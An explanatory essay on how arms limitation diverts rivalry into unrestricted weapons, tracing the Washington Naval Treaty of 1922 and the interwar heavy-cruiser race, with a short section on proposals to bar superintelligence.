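# How Limiting One Weapon Diverts an Arms Race into Others: The Washington Naval Treaty, the ABM Treaty and Proposals to Bar Superintelligence

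## Why a limit on one weapon can move a rivalry into another

Arms limitation is an agreement between rival states to restrict some of their weapons, usually one class at a time. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the largest guns afloat. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most defences against incoming nuclear missiles. After both agreements, competition continued in weapons that the rules left open or limited only loosely. These were cruisers and aircraft carriers between the wars, and missiles with several warheads in the 1970s. States could keep racing to build these weapons without breaking the treaties.

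Diversion here means shifting competitive effort (money, factories, skilled people) from a limited class of weapon or activity into one that is unlimited or loosely limited. Much depends on how the rule's text defines its categories, whether by weight, gun size or some other measure.

### Three forms of diversion

In the simplest case, rivals shift their effort to something the rule does not cover, either a different weapon or a form of the same weapon that the drafters missed. Before the First World War, the European powers outlawed only poison gas released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes as technically allowable.

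A loose limit on a weapon can also draw effort into that weapon, with the maximum allowed becoming the standard design. The 1922 treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number. In *The Urge to Compete*, Gray (1974) quotes the Australian international relations scholar Hedley Bull, who wrote in 1971 that within two years all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the maximum permitted size.

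Finally, effort can move from numbers into quality, because a navy that may not add battleships can still improve the ones it has. The 1922 treaty allowed some modernisation, and the United States and Japan used this to make their battleships substantially better in combat, according to John Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Britain did not, and British officials complained that the Americans were breaking the terms. This kind of diversion is easy to miss because refitting ships does not change their number.

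### Huntington and Bull

In *Arms Races*, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) gave an early general account of why this happens. He defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, driven by conflicting purposes or mutual fears. A state can add to its forces quantitatively, with more of the same weapons, or qualitatively, by replacing them with better ones. Each side wants a certain ratio of strength to its rival, whichever weapons make up the balance, so a treaty that caps one weapon doesn't remove that wish. He thought agreements seldom disarm anyone. Instead, they take certain areas out of the competition and "thereby direct that competition into other channels".

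Huntington also argued that limits on numbers push states towards quality, while limits on innovation push them towards numbers. He welcomed the push towards quality. He compared a quantitative race to a marathon of unknown length, which ends when somebody is exhausted or when the side about to fall behind attacks. It takes a growing share of national income and manpower, so governments stir up hostility to keep the public willing to pay. He saw a qualitative race as more like a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. No lead lasts, the two sides stay roughly equal, and new weapons replace old ones instead of adding to them. He therefore concluded that a treaty limiting numbers makes war less likely and a treaty limiting innovation makes it more likely. He feared, for example, that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles could be disastrous if it set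 off a race in bombers and bases.

This argument rests on little historical evidence. Huntington worked from a list of thirteen arms races since 1840, and his conclusions depend heavily on when each race is said to have ended. He dated the end of the Anglo-German naval race to 1912, so he counted it as ending peacefully. Gray agreed with the political scientist John Mueller that it could just as well be extended to 1914, in which case a race with a large qualitative element ended in a world war. The editors who reprinted Huntington's essay for the Federation of American Scientists in 1987 worried instead that missiles had cut warning times so far that a war nobody wanted might start. Equality between the two sides does little to prevent such a war, and a technical advance that rewards whoever fires first would make it more likely.

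Bull was less sanguine about where effort goes. His 1961 book, *The Control of the Arms Race*, held that arms races grow out of political conflicts and subside with them, as Krepon (2012), in *Hedley Bull*, recounts. The book also warned that an arms race need not lead to war but can take directions that undermine security. Bull applied the interwar navies to the nuclear rivalry in his 1971 paper, written while American and Soviet negotiators were discussing limits on strategic weapons. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, the historian Ernest May summarises the warning: limits on big-gun warships had stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines, and something similar could follow if the superpowers limited only nuclear weapons of intercontinental range. (Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of the 1972 agreements, had his own phrase for what remained, "permitted channels".)

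Huntington and Bull both expected a limit on one weapon to divert a rivalry into others. Huntington thought negotiators could use this to steer rivals into a safer kind of race. Bull thought the naval negotiators had not foreseen it and that their successors should anticipate it.

The treaties that states are willing to sign may be the kind that divert a rivalry into other weapons. Huntington argued that narrow agreements are the easiest to reach, because each party can foresee their effect on the balance of power, and that states agree more easily on weapons that matter less. Lamberth and Scharre, who studied a much longer record, also conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. If they are right, a typical successful treaty leaves the parties many other weapons to build.

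### A budget of 100

Suppose a state spends 100 a year on arms, with 60 going to one weapon and 40 to everything else. A treaty bans the first weapon and the state complies. The ban frees 60, and the state spends some of it on weapons that are still legal.

If none of the 60 spent on the limited weapon moves to another weapon, total spending falls from 100 to 40. If 20 moves, the total is 60. If all 60 moves, the total is back at 100 and the treaty has saved no money. These outcomes rank from best to worst in that order only if the new weapon is exactly as dangerous as the old one.

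If each unit of spending on the banned weapon counts as one unit of danger, the ban removes 60 units of danger. The new weapon could be, for example, half as dangerous or four times as dangerous per unit of spending. The 40 that the ban leaves untouched is the same in every case, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Amount moved | Total spending after the ban | Danger added if the new weapon is half as dangerous | Danger added if it is four times as dangerous |
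|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| 60 | 100 | 30 | 240 |

If the state moves all 60 into the milder weapon, its total spending stays the same and the danger halves, from 60 to 30. If it moves only 20 into the worse weapon, its total spending falls by 40 per cent but the danger rises from 60 to 80. The ban reduces the danger only if the amount moved, multiplied by the new weapon's danger relative to the old one, is less than 60. It therefore increases the danger if 20 moves into a weapon more than three times as dangerous as the old one, or if all 60 moves into a weapon that is any more dangerous.

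Real danger does not rise in a straight line with spending, and it depends on what the rival builds in reply, but the gap between spending and danger also appears in the historical record. Huntington gives British naval spending as £35.5 million in 1903–04 and £32.2 million in 1908–09. In between, Britain introduced the Dreadnought, a battleship armed throughout with heavy guns, which sharply reduced the value of every older battleship. Britain had 63 of the older type against Germany's 26. By 1908 it had authorised twelve Dreadnoughts against Germany's nine. The budget alone would have suggested that the rivalry was cooling, but Germany had gained a chance to start again from near parity.

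### Telling a treaty's effect from everything else

Whether a limit caused diversion, and whether the diversion did harm, comes down to four questions.

If states did not build more of the weapons the treaty left unlimited, there is no diversion to explain. Even if they did, the timing is weak evidence that the limit was the cause, because states also shift effort between weapons without a treaty. A state whose budget has room for only one big arms race at a time will do so. Huntington notes that Germany turned to a naval race with Britain when its land race with France slackened in the mid-1890s, and went back to its army when the naval race slackened in 1912.

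Cabinet minutes, staff plans and budget testimony can show that officials chose a weapon because a treaty had closed off another. But an official who already wanted the weapon also has a motive to cite the treaty. Gray observed that American defence agencies used the Soviet Union as a general justification when they were really competing with one another for resources, and a treaty can be used in the same way. Internal planning papers are therefore probably better evidence than speeches in which officials ask a legislature for money.

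The hardest of the four questions is whether building of the unrestricted weapon would have risen anyway. In the budget example, suppose that 15 of the 20 would have gone to the new weapon even without a ban, because the technology had matured. The treaty then moved only 5. Huntington's theory makes the question harder still for the shift from numbers to quality. He held that races between states able to innovate tend to become races in quality on their own, so a rise in quality after a cap on numbers may owe little to the cap.

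The same doubt applies to the weapon that the treaty limits. If the parties were about to stop building it anyway, the treaty freed no money and diverted nothing. The policy analyst Bruce Berkowitz argued this about the 1922 treaty, saying that domestic politics already ruled out heavy spending on battleships. Maurer's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer disputes this with evidence from the time. Earlier attempts at a naval agreement had failed, Britain had reluctantly decided to compete with American and Japanese shipbuilding, and a senior British admiral was still arguing in January 1921 that capital ships would decide an Anglo-American war. That evidence also counts against Huntington's suggestion that agreement came partly because many people, especially Americans, thought the battleship was past its peak. Maurer's argument is stronger than Berkowitz's, at least about what the governments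 intended.

Whether the shift to new weapons made the rivalry more or less dangerous depends heavily on what one compares it with. Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), calls the ten-year pause in battleship building "a fiction" because competition moved into heavy cruisers and submarines. He describes the cruisers as unconstrained, which overlooks the cap on their size. The opposite verdict appears in Goldstein and Maurer, where much the same facts are taken to show that the cruiser race of the 1920s was much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race the treaty prevented. Krepon compares the treaty with an end to competition, which was not available. The battleship race is the fairer comparison, though it rests on a forecast of what three governments would have built.

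Cost and provocation matter, but for nuclear weapons the central issue is whether a new system makes a first strike look more attractive. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be used. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser also asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself in its circumstances. He considers arming dangerous when it suits those circumstances badly. By that standard, some diversion is sensible defence. For example, a state might give up one weapon and buy a modest substitute to guard its coast without making anyone much less safe.

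### Why the question has returned

The problem has returned with proposals for governments to bar superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while leaving the rest of AI open to competition. Such a rule would have to draw a line within a single technology that has many uses. Lamberth and Scharre, who write about military AI, liken AI to electricity and doubt that a simple "no AI" rule could work, because nobody could be sure what counted. Diversion might also be cheaper than it was for navies. A shipyard forbidden to build a battleship had to design and lay down a different ship, while an AI company forbidden to build superintelligence could perhaps move most of its staff and computers to work just outside the ban.

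## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: what it limited and what it left open

In the five years before the Washington conference, the United States, Japan and Britain all planned new battle fleets. The American programme of 1916 called for ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By November 1921 the navy had finished one, the Maryland, and had spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen. President Woodrow Wilson had also asked in 1919 for over fifty first-line ships, with which the American fleet would have surpassed the British one (Somogyi and Blanton, *The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022).

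Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018). The first ship, the Nagato, was complete, and the second, the Mutsu, was almost complete. Six more were under construction or had materials ready, and the last eight existed only as plans.

Britain came out of the war almost bankrupt and with no battleships on the slipways. In 1921 it ordered four. *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), by New Zealand's delegate to the conference, gives their size as nearly 50,000 tons each and their cost as about £10 million each. Britain probably did not mean to build them. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, historians generally agree that Britain confirmed the orders a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury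 had no intention of paying for the ships.

All three governments had reasons to stop. The American wartime boom had ended in a deep recession, and cutting military spending was popular. Japanese moderates feared that a race would damage their economy. The navy minister, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, also saw that a mutual limit would shrink the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes. Japan's economy was only 18 per cent of the size of America's, by Naval Gazing's figure, so even 60 per cent of the American tonnage was far more than Japan could have hoped for in an open race.

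### Hughes's opening proposal

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each navy to give up. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) contains the speech and the detailed plan. Hughes argued that rules about how to compete would fail because "one program inevitably leads to another". He wanted immediate cuts and a "naval holiday" of at least ten years without new capital ships.

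| | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage given up | Capital ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 | 10 |

Japan would also cancel the eight ships it had not begun. The Spectator (1921) put the total to be scrapped at 66, which evidently leaves out the four British ships that were still only planned. With them, the total is 70 ships and almost 1.9 million tons.

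Hughes treated capital-ship tonnage as the measure of a navy's strength and proposed limits on other classes in the same 5:5:3 ratio. The United States and Britain would each be allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, 90,000 tons of submarines and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers. Japan would be allowed 270,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 54,000 tons of submarines and 48,000 tons of carriers. He left out only naval aircraft, arguing that a navy could easily adapt commercial ones.

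If the other powers had accepted the whole American plan, they would have had few kinds of warship left to race in. The plan is therefore evidence against Bull's belief that the naval negotiators did not foresee diversion. The Americans tried to limit the alternatives to battleships but could not get the others to agree.

### The Mutsu and the Pacific bases

Japan's naval experts wanted 70 per cent of the American capital-ship tonnage, and Hughes offered 60. Japan also objected to scrapping the Mutsu, which Hughes's plan required because it left each of the three powers only one capital ship of the newest kind. The Mutsu had just entered service, and Japanese schoolchildren had helped to pay for her.

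Japan kept the Mutsu, and the United States and Britain then wanted compensation. The United States completed two of its unfinished battleships, the Colorado and the West Virginia. Britain had nothing comparable under construction, so it got permission to build two new battleships as an exception to the holiday from battleship building. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, asked for two of the very large ships already planned, but Hughes held him to 35,000 tons each. Britain agreed to scrap four older ships when the new pair was ready.

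Kato still had to justify 60 per cent at home. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American diplomatic record from 1936, reproduces the relevant minutes. Kato said that reports of new fortifications on American islands in the Pacific alarmed the Japanese public, and that a freeze on fortifications would help him. Hughes first suggested a looser arrangement in which either country could fortify after giving notice, and the other could then leave the naval agreement. He accepted the freeze only as part of a wider settlement.

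Article XIX barred the United States, Britain and Japan from building new fortifications or naval bases, enlarging repair facilities or strengthening coast defences on specified Pacific possessions. The American possessions included the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. Britain's included Hong Kong but not Australia or New Zealand, and Japan's included Formosa and several island groups outside its home islands. According to Salmond, the purpose was to stop any of the three from using bases to shorten the effective distance to the others. Without such a clause, a navy that had accepted fewer ships could have made up some of the difference by basing them closer to its rival.

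### The terms

*Foreign Relations of the United States* contains the full text of the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922). The treaty's main limits, in tons of standard displacement, were as follows.

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | All other warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ship | 35,000 | 27,000 (up to two of 33,000) | 10,000 |
| Largest gun | 16 inches | 8 inches | 8 inches |
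| United States, total | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit |
| Britain, total | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit |
| Japan, total | 315,000 | 81,000 | no limit |
| France, total | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit |
| Italy, total | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit |

The treaty limited both the size of each capital ship and each country's total capital ship tonnage. At the maximum size of 35,000 tons, the United States and Britain could each have fifteen ships within their 525,000 tons, and Japan could have nine within its 315,000. The treaty's replacement tables would have brought the three fleets to these numbers by 1942. France and Italy could each divide their 175,000 tons as they liked, for example into five ships of 35,000 tons or seven of 25,000. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not total cruiser tonnage, so a country could build as many cruisers as it could pay for.

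The holiday on building capital ships ran for ten years from 12 November 1921. After that, a navy could start building a capital ship's replacement when the old ship was seventeen years old and replace it at twenty. France and Italy, whose fleets were weaker and older, could begin some new ships from 1927. When refitting existing capital ships, a navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each, but the three largest navies could not change the side armour or the size, number or general mounting of the main guns.

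The carrier totals were much higher than the 80,000 tons Hughes had first offered. The official account in the Australian Press Association's *Washington Conference* shows that at the end of December the negotiators based the totals on the number of ships each navy wanted. Kato asked for three ships totalling 81,000 tons, or 27,000 each, and the Americans and British took five each at the same size. Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the British navy, stressed that carriers were still experimental. The treaty therefore let a navy replace any carrier that existed or was under construction in November 1921, whatever its age. It also allowed each power to convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap.

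The treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards each country's limit on total carrier tonnage.

The drafters did close several other routes around the limits. No party could build an oversized warship for a foreign customer, sell a warship to another navy, or, in wartime, take over a ship it was building for someone else. Kato had warned that large merchant ships might undermine the cruiser limit, and the treaty forbade peacetime preparations to arm them, apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

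### Why cruisers, destroyers and submarines had no limit on numbers

Britain objected first. At the second public session, on 15 November, Balfour accepted the ratio for capital ships but wanted freedom to build cruisers and other small warships, as Douglas recounts in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*. He argued that an empire with long coastlines and scattered territories had to protect its trade routes. The Evening Post's *Naval Limitation* (1921) mentions a suggestion that these cruisers should be light ships, of no value in a fleet battle but invaluable for convoys and scouting. Naval Gazing reports that the British thought they needed 70 cruisers, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted them to have.

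A fixed ratio suited battleships better than cruisers. Battleships existed mainly to fight other battleships, so a navy could accept fewer if its rival did the same. The number of cruisers Britain needed depended mostly on the length of its sea routes rather than on how many cruisers Japan or America had.

Submarines made agreement harder still. Britain wanted to abolish them, and Lee offered to scrap the whole British submarine fleet of 80,000 tons if the others scrapped theirs. Salmond explains that during the war Britain needed at least three thousand vessels to deal with German submarines, though on average no more than nine or ten were operating near its coast at any one time.

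France refused. Its delegates had reluctantly accepted a small battle fleet, and they described the submarine as the defensive weapon of a country with few battleships. Lee suspected a different purpose and read out an article by a French naval officer, Captain Castex, who thought the submarine could at last overthrow British naval power. France's Admiral de Bon called the article a "monstrosity" and disowned it.

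On 24 December Hughes proposed limiting America and Britain to 60,000 tons of submarines each and holding the other three navies at their existing levels, which for France meant 31,500 tons. Four days later France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines and more than 300,000 tons of other auxiliary ships. Balfour replied that Britain would then accept no limit on any ship that could fight submarines, including cruisers and destroyers.

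France has usually taken the blame for the treaty's failure to limit submarines and cruisers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* calls this not entirely fair, since Italy, Japan and to some extent the United States also opposed abolishing submarines. American officers wanted submarines to defend the Pacific islands. Douglas's documents suggest that Britain would have held out for free cruiser building in any case. On 27 December, the day before the French refusal, Hughes received a letter from Balfour saying that Britain could not limit its anti-submarine vessels if submarines were only reduced in number. Winston Churchill had already written secretly to Balfour that, if submarines were not abolished, Britain must insist on "absolute freedom" to build ships under about 10,000 tons, even if the conference broke down.

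If France had accepted Hughes's compromise, the treaty would probably have limited submarines but still not the number of cruisers. Only abolishing submarines entirely might have changed the British position, and no other delegation supported that. The five powers signed a separate treaty restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships, but France never ratified it and it never took effect.

The treaty set no limit on aircraft. Salmond regretted this and thought the treaty could be criticized for restricting battleships while leaving aircraft, the most formidable future threat to them, free to develop.

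### The 10,000-ton line

The treaty defined a capital ship as any new warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Without such a definition, a navy could have built a small battleship and called it a cruiser. The treaty did not cap the number of warships a navy could build within both limits.

Hughes's plan in November already included the 8-inch gun limit, but it set no size limit for an individual cruiser. The 10,000-ton limit appeared as a rough figure in Churchill's letter and then in the proposal that the naval committee discussed in late December. Japan and Italy agreed to it at that meeting, while the French waited for instructions.

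Naval Gazing traces the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns to Britain's Hawkins class, large cruisers designed during the war to hunt commerce raiders. They displaced slightly under 10,000 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. Naval Gazing cites no document for the connection, but the match is close, and a lower limit would have put some of Britain's newest cruisers outside the rules. The chosen limit required no navy to give up a cruiser.

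The Hawkins-class ships were among the largest cruisers of the time, and most others were much smaller. A limit high enough to allow them therefore left every navy room to build cruisers far larger than most of those it owned, and all five signatories soon did.

### What happened to the battleships

By Salmond's count, the treaty required the United States to destroy or disarm thirty capital ships, Britain twenty and Japan eighteen. Some of these losses mattered little. Hughes's list of older British ships included several that Britain had already scrapped, and Naval Gazing argues that the Royal Navy lacked the men and money to keep all the rest in service. Britain would probably never have completed its four giant ships even without the treaty.

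The unfinished American and Japanese ships are better evidence of what the treaty stopped. After the compromise over the Mutsu, the Americans gave up thirteen and the Japanese six. Of these nineteen modern ships, only four survived, as aircraft carriers. Berkowitz's argument that the powers were giving up battleships anyway seems reasonable for Britain's new ships, but much weaker for the American and Japanese ones.

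The money the treaty saved is harder to estimate. Four British ships at £10 million each would have cost £40 million, more than the £32.2 million Britain spent on its entire navy in 1908–09, although prices had risen a great deal since. But Britain saved that money only if the Treasury would otherwise have paid for the ships. The United States lost most of the $330 million it had already spent but avoided the cost of finishing and running its ships. Salmond considered the treaty's main purpose financial. He did not expect smaller navies to stop countries from going to war, though he thought ending the competition removed a temptation to strike a growing rival early.

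Battleship building almost stopped. Britain laid down its two permitted ships, the Nelson and the Rodney, in 1922. None of the three largest navies started another until 1937, partly because the London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the building holiday by five years. France and Italy began no battleships during the original ten years, and France then laid down the Dunkerque in 1932. The long gap severely damaged the private British firms that built battleships. Admiral David Beatty had argued unsuccessfully at the conference for slow but continuous building instead of a holiday.

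### Compliance without inspectors

The treaty relied on detailed scrapping rules, notices between governments and the difficulty of hiding a battleship. It gave no country the right to inspect another's shipyards.

Each navy had six months after the treaty came into force to make its surplus ships incapable of fighting, and eighteen months to finish disposing of them. In the first stage, it had to remove the guns, the moving parts of the turrets, the fire-control instruments, the ammunition and the radio equipment. It also had to take out either the conning tower and side armour or the engines. It then had to sink each ship or break it up, though each country could convert one into a target instead. Some of this work left public evidence, such as a 1924 photograph in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* of workers cutting up a 12-inch gun from the battleship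 Delaware.

For each new capital ship or carrier, a government had to tell the others when it authorised the ship, laid the keel and completed the work, and give the standard displacement, length, beam and draught. The others could roughly check the weight from the dimensions, because a floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh about one ton. A government could still cheat by understating the draught. On a hull 600 feet long and 65 feet wide, one foot of draught amounts to roughly 800 tons. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent before the cheating became increasingly obvious.

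Standard displacement also required some trust, since no ship ever went to sea fully equipped but without fuel. The Americans had wanted fuel left out because their ships needed more of it to cross the Pacific, and counting it would have left them less weight for guns and armour.

The treaty had no court to settle disputes about its meaning. One dispute was over whether navies could alter old battleships so that their guns pointed higher and fired further. Naval Gazing reports that the Americans first read the refit rules as a ban and the British disagreed, which is hard to reconcile with the British complaints about American refits in Maurer's chapter. The Americans eventually made the alteration.

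The powers complied better with the treaty's limits on the number of ships than with its limits on tonnage. In *Naval Limitation* (1927), The Spectator judged that they had observed the capital-ship agreement. Naval Gazing describes extensive Japanese cheating on tonnage, worst in some cruisers of the 1930s, but still credits the treaty with constraining the number of ships and, to a reasonable extent, their size.

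A country that wanted to exceed the limits openly had to leave the treaty. The treaty ran until at least 31 December 1936, and any of the five powers could end it for all of them on or after that date by giving two years' notice. A battleship took several years to build, so the notice period gave the other powers time to start their own before a new one could join the fleet. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired two years later.

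## Cruisers from 1922 to 1936: the race left open and the attempt to close it

Most modern cruisers in service in 1922 weighed between 4,000 and 6,000 tons and carried guns of about 6 inches. The American Omaha class, then under construction, was unusually large at about 7,000 tons. Navies had built bigger "armoured cruisers" before 1914, some with guns of 8 inches or more, but battlecruisers had since taken over their work. Among modern cruisers, only Britain's five Hawkins-class ships came close to the Washington limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

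Eight years later the five signatories had built, begun or authorised 66 cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, the type that became known as the heavy cruiser.

| | February 1922 | Early 1930 | End of 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 23 | 18 |
| Britain and Australia | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Japan | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| France | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Italy | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 5 | 66 | 59 |

These figures leave out the old armoured cruisers. The British figures for 1922 and 1930 include the Hawkins class. American yards had not yet begun about half of the 23 ships Congress had authorised by 1930. Of the 62 ships new since the treaty, 56 were designed to weigh 10,000 tons, the maximum allowed.

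### What designers gave up to stay within 10,000 tons

The Japanese constructor Hiraga Yuzuru was working on a cruiser with 8-inch guns in 1921, before the Washington conference met. It became the Furutaka class, with six 7.9-inch guns and a planned displacement of 7,100 tons. In July 1922, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the navy proposed four more cruisers at the full 10,000 tons, which became the Myoko class, and two of the smaller kind. The government authorised the four larger ships in March 1923. Britain began its County class in 1924 and the United States its Pensacola class in 1926.

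| Class | First ship begun | Main guns | Design speed (knots) | Design weight (tons) | Actual weight (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furutaka (Japan) | 1922 | six 7.9-inch | 34.5 | 7,100 | about 8,000 |
| Myoko (Japan) | 1924 | ten 7.9-inch | 35.5 | 10,000 | about 11,000 |
| County (Britain) | 1924 | eight 8-inch | 31.5 | 10,000 | just under 10,000 |
| Pensacola (United States) | 1926 | ten 8-inch | 32.5 | 10,000 | about 9,100 |

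Eight or ten 8-inch guns and a speed above 30 knots used up most of the 10,000-ton limit, usually leaving little for armour. The County class had thick plating around the magazines but almost no armour along the sides. Weapons and Warfare describes the first two French ships as virtually unprotected and the third, the Suffren, as having only a narrow strip of armour 50 millimetres thick over her machinery. American designers cut so much weight from the Pensacola that she came out some 900 tons under the limit, which they could have used for armour. Hiraga saved weight by making the armour belt part of the hull's structure, but the Myoko class still ended up well over the limit.

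Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, told his colleagues in 1930 that the treaty cruiser was "an artificial type" that broke the rules of good design, as Braisted recounts in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991). A navy free to choose would probably have built a smaller ship with lighter guns or a larger one with proper armour. Britain tried a smaller, cheaper type, the York, with six 8-inch guns on about 8,250 tons, but built only two.

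### Why each navy wanted them

In July 1922 Japan's navy publicly denied that it was evading the treaty by making up in small ships what it had lost in battleships. Papers Past's *Japan's Navy*, a newspaper cable from Tokyo, reports the navy's defence that its new programme of cruisers, destroyers and submarines was 13,935 tons smaller than the one planned in 1921. Japan was putting more of its tonnage for smaller warships into large cruisers, but if that figure is right, it was not adding to the total it had planned earlier.

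The navy's internal papers, which Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer draws on, connect these ships much more closely with the battleship ratio. Japan's defence policy of 1923 named the United States as the main likely enemy. The accompanying strategy called for submarines to wear down the American battle fleet on its way across the Pacific, so that Japan's smaller fleet could fight it on better terms. By the late 1920s the naval staff had given heavy cruisers the same task and regarded them as "semi-capital ships". A 1929 staff study stressed the cruisers' range, which would let the Americans link up Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines. Japanese planners concluded that their navy needed at least 70 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength.

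The dates weaken this evidence somewhat. The papers on heavy cruisers come from 1928 and 1929, after Japan had finished or begun most of its twelve ships and while its officers were preparing for another naval conference. The 1923 strategy is closer to the decision to build, but the part written in response to the ratio was mainly about submarines.

The ratio also drove effort into training, which no treaty limited. Admiral Kato Kanji had opposed the ratio at Washington, but the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo (no relation), accepted it. As commander of the fleet, Kato Kanji ordered relentless night exercises, and in August 1927 four of his cruisers collided in the dark, with 120 casualties. He told his commanders that the navy had put all its energies into such drills since accepting the ratio.

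Britain mainly wanted a large number of cruisers. Its figure of seventy came from Admiral John Jellicoe, who had toured the empire in 1919–20. The treaty let Britain build all seventy, but Weapons and Warfare notes that the high limit on size made them unaffordable. The navy felt it had to match the largest foreign cruisers because a British ship with 6-inch guns might meet one with 8-inch guns, and each large cruiser cost far more than a small one built to protect trade.

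American officers wanted long-range cruisers because the western Pacific was at least 5,000 miles from the American west coast, and the treaty's freeze on fortifications prevented the United States from developing Guam as a base on the way. Long-range ships had to be large. The freeze therefore increased the demand for large cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number.

The General Board, the senior officers who advised the American navy secretary, had a second reason. They wanted a navy equal to Britain's and suspected that any agreement favouring small cruisers would preserve British superiority. Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships that it could arm as cruisers. The Board ranked the treaty cruiser second only to the battleship.

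Congress was slower to pay for cruisers. It authorised eight in 1924, but the United States had begun only two by 1927. According to Braisted, the British Empire was then building thirteen and Japan was building or planning eight. Jon Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, compared all modern cruisers built or being built in 1927 and found that Japan had 214,000 tons and the United States 155,000.

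### Why the Geneva conference of 1927 failed

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to extend the treaty's limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined. Britain, Japan and the United States met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August 1927 but did not reach an agreement.

The Americans proposed extending the battleship ratio of 5:5:3 to every type of ship. They offered a single cruiser total of 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and would let each navy choose its own designs within that total. The British wanted to divide cruisers into two classes, strictly limit those with 8-inch guns and keep at least seventy cruisers in all. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's authority on arms limitation, calculated that the British plan came to about 600,000 tons.

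The two plans were hard to combine. A total of 300,000 tons would give the United States thirty ships of 10,000 tons. If Britain divided the same total among seventy ships, each would weigh less than 4,300 tons and be badly outgunned by an American treaty cruiser. A total of 600,000 tons would suit Britain, but the United States could claim equality only by doubling its plans, and Congress had not paid even for the first eight ships.

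The Americans eventually accepted 400,000 tons. Jones assumed that this would allow the United States twenty-five heavy cruisers. But the main point of the British plan was to limit the number of heavy cruisers, and Braisted thinks Jones was probably quite wrong. Jones also felt deceived, because he had visited London the year before and had come away thinking that the British accepted equality. At one point Lord Cecil, a British delegate, became so abusive towards him that the head of the American delegation threatened to leave.

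The quarrel concealed another one with Japan. On 16 July Japanese and British negotiators worked out a compromise that would have given Japan 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers. Navy Vice-Minister Osumi Mineo, in Tokyo, ordered the Japanese delegates to withdraw it and hold out for 70. The American naval advisers thought even 65 was too much. Asada quotes the Japanese delegate Ishii Kikujiro as later saying that a violent argument with the Americans would soon have become unavoidable. An Anglo-American bargain might therefore not have saved the conference.

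*The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* reports that governments blamed the naval specialists, concluding that they could not agree among themselves and should only advise at future conferences. The specialists had been rigid, but their navies did have different needs because of geography. Each navy wanted the strictest limits on the ships it needed least. In 1928 Britain and France proposed limiting heavy cruisers strictly and leaving smaller ones unlimited, and the General Board found this "totally unacceptable".

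After the Geneva conference failed to close the gap in the treaty, Britain announced that it would build only one of the three cruisers planned for the following year, Time reported. But the failure led Congress to approve another fifteen heavy cruisers in February 1929, the largest single addition in the cruiser race, which brought the American total to 23.

### The bargain at London in 1930

Ambassador Hugh Gibson, who had led the American delegation at Geneva, reopened the question in April 1929 by suggesting a "yardstick". The navies would value each cruiser by its weight, age and guns instead of comparing raw tonnage. Jones reckoned that a 6-inch gun was worth 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because it fired faster and was equally effective at normal battle ranges. He also thought a cruiser kept 60 per cent of its value at the end of its twenty-year life, while the General Board said 50. If these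 factors are multiplied, a twenty-year-old 5,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns counts as 2,880 tons by Jones's figures and 2,400 tons with the Board's allowance for age.

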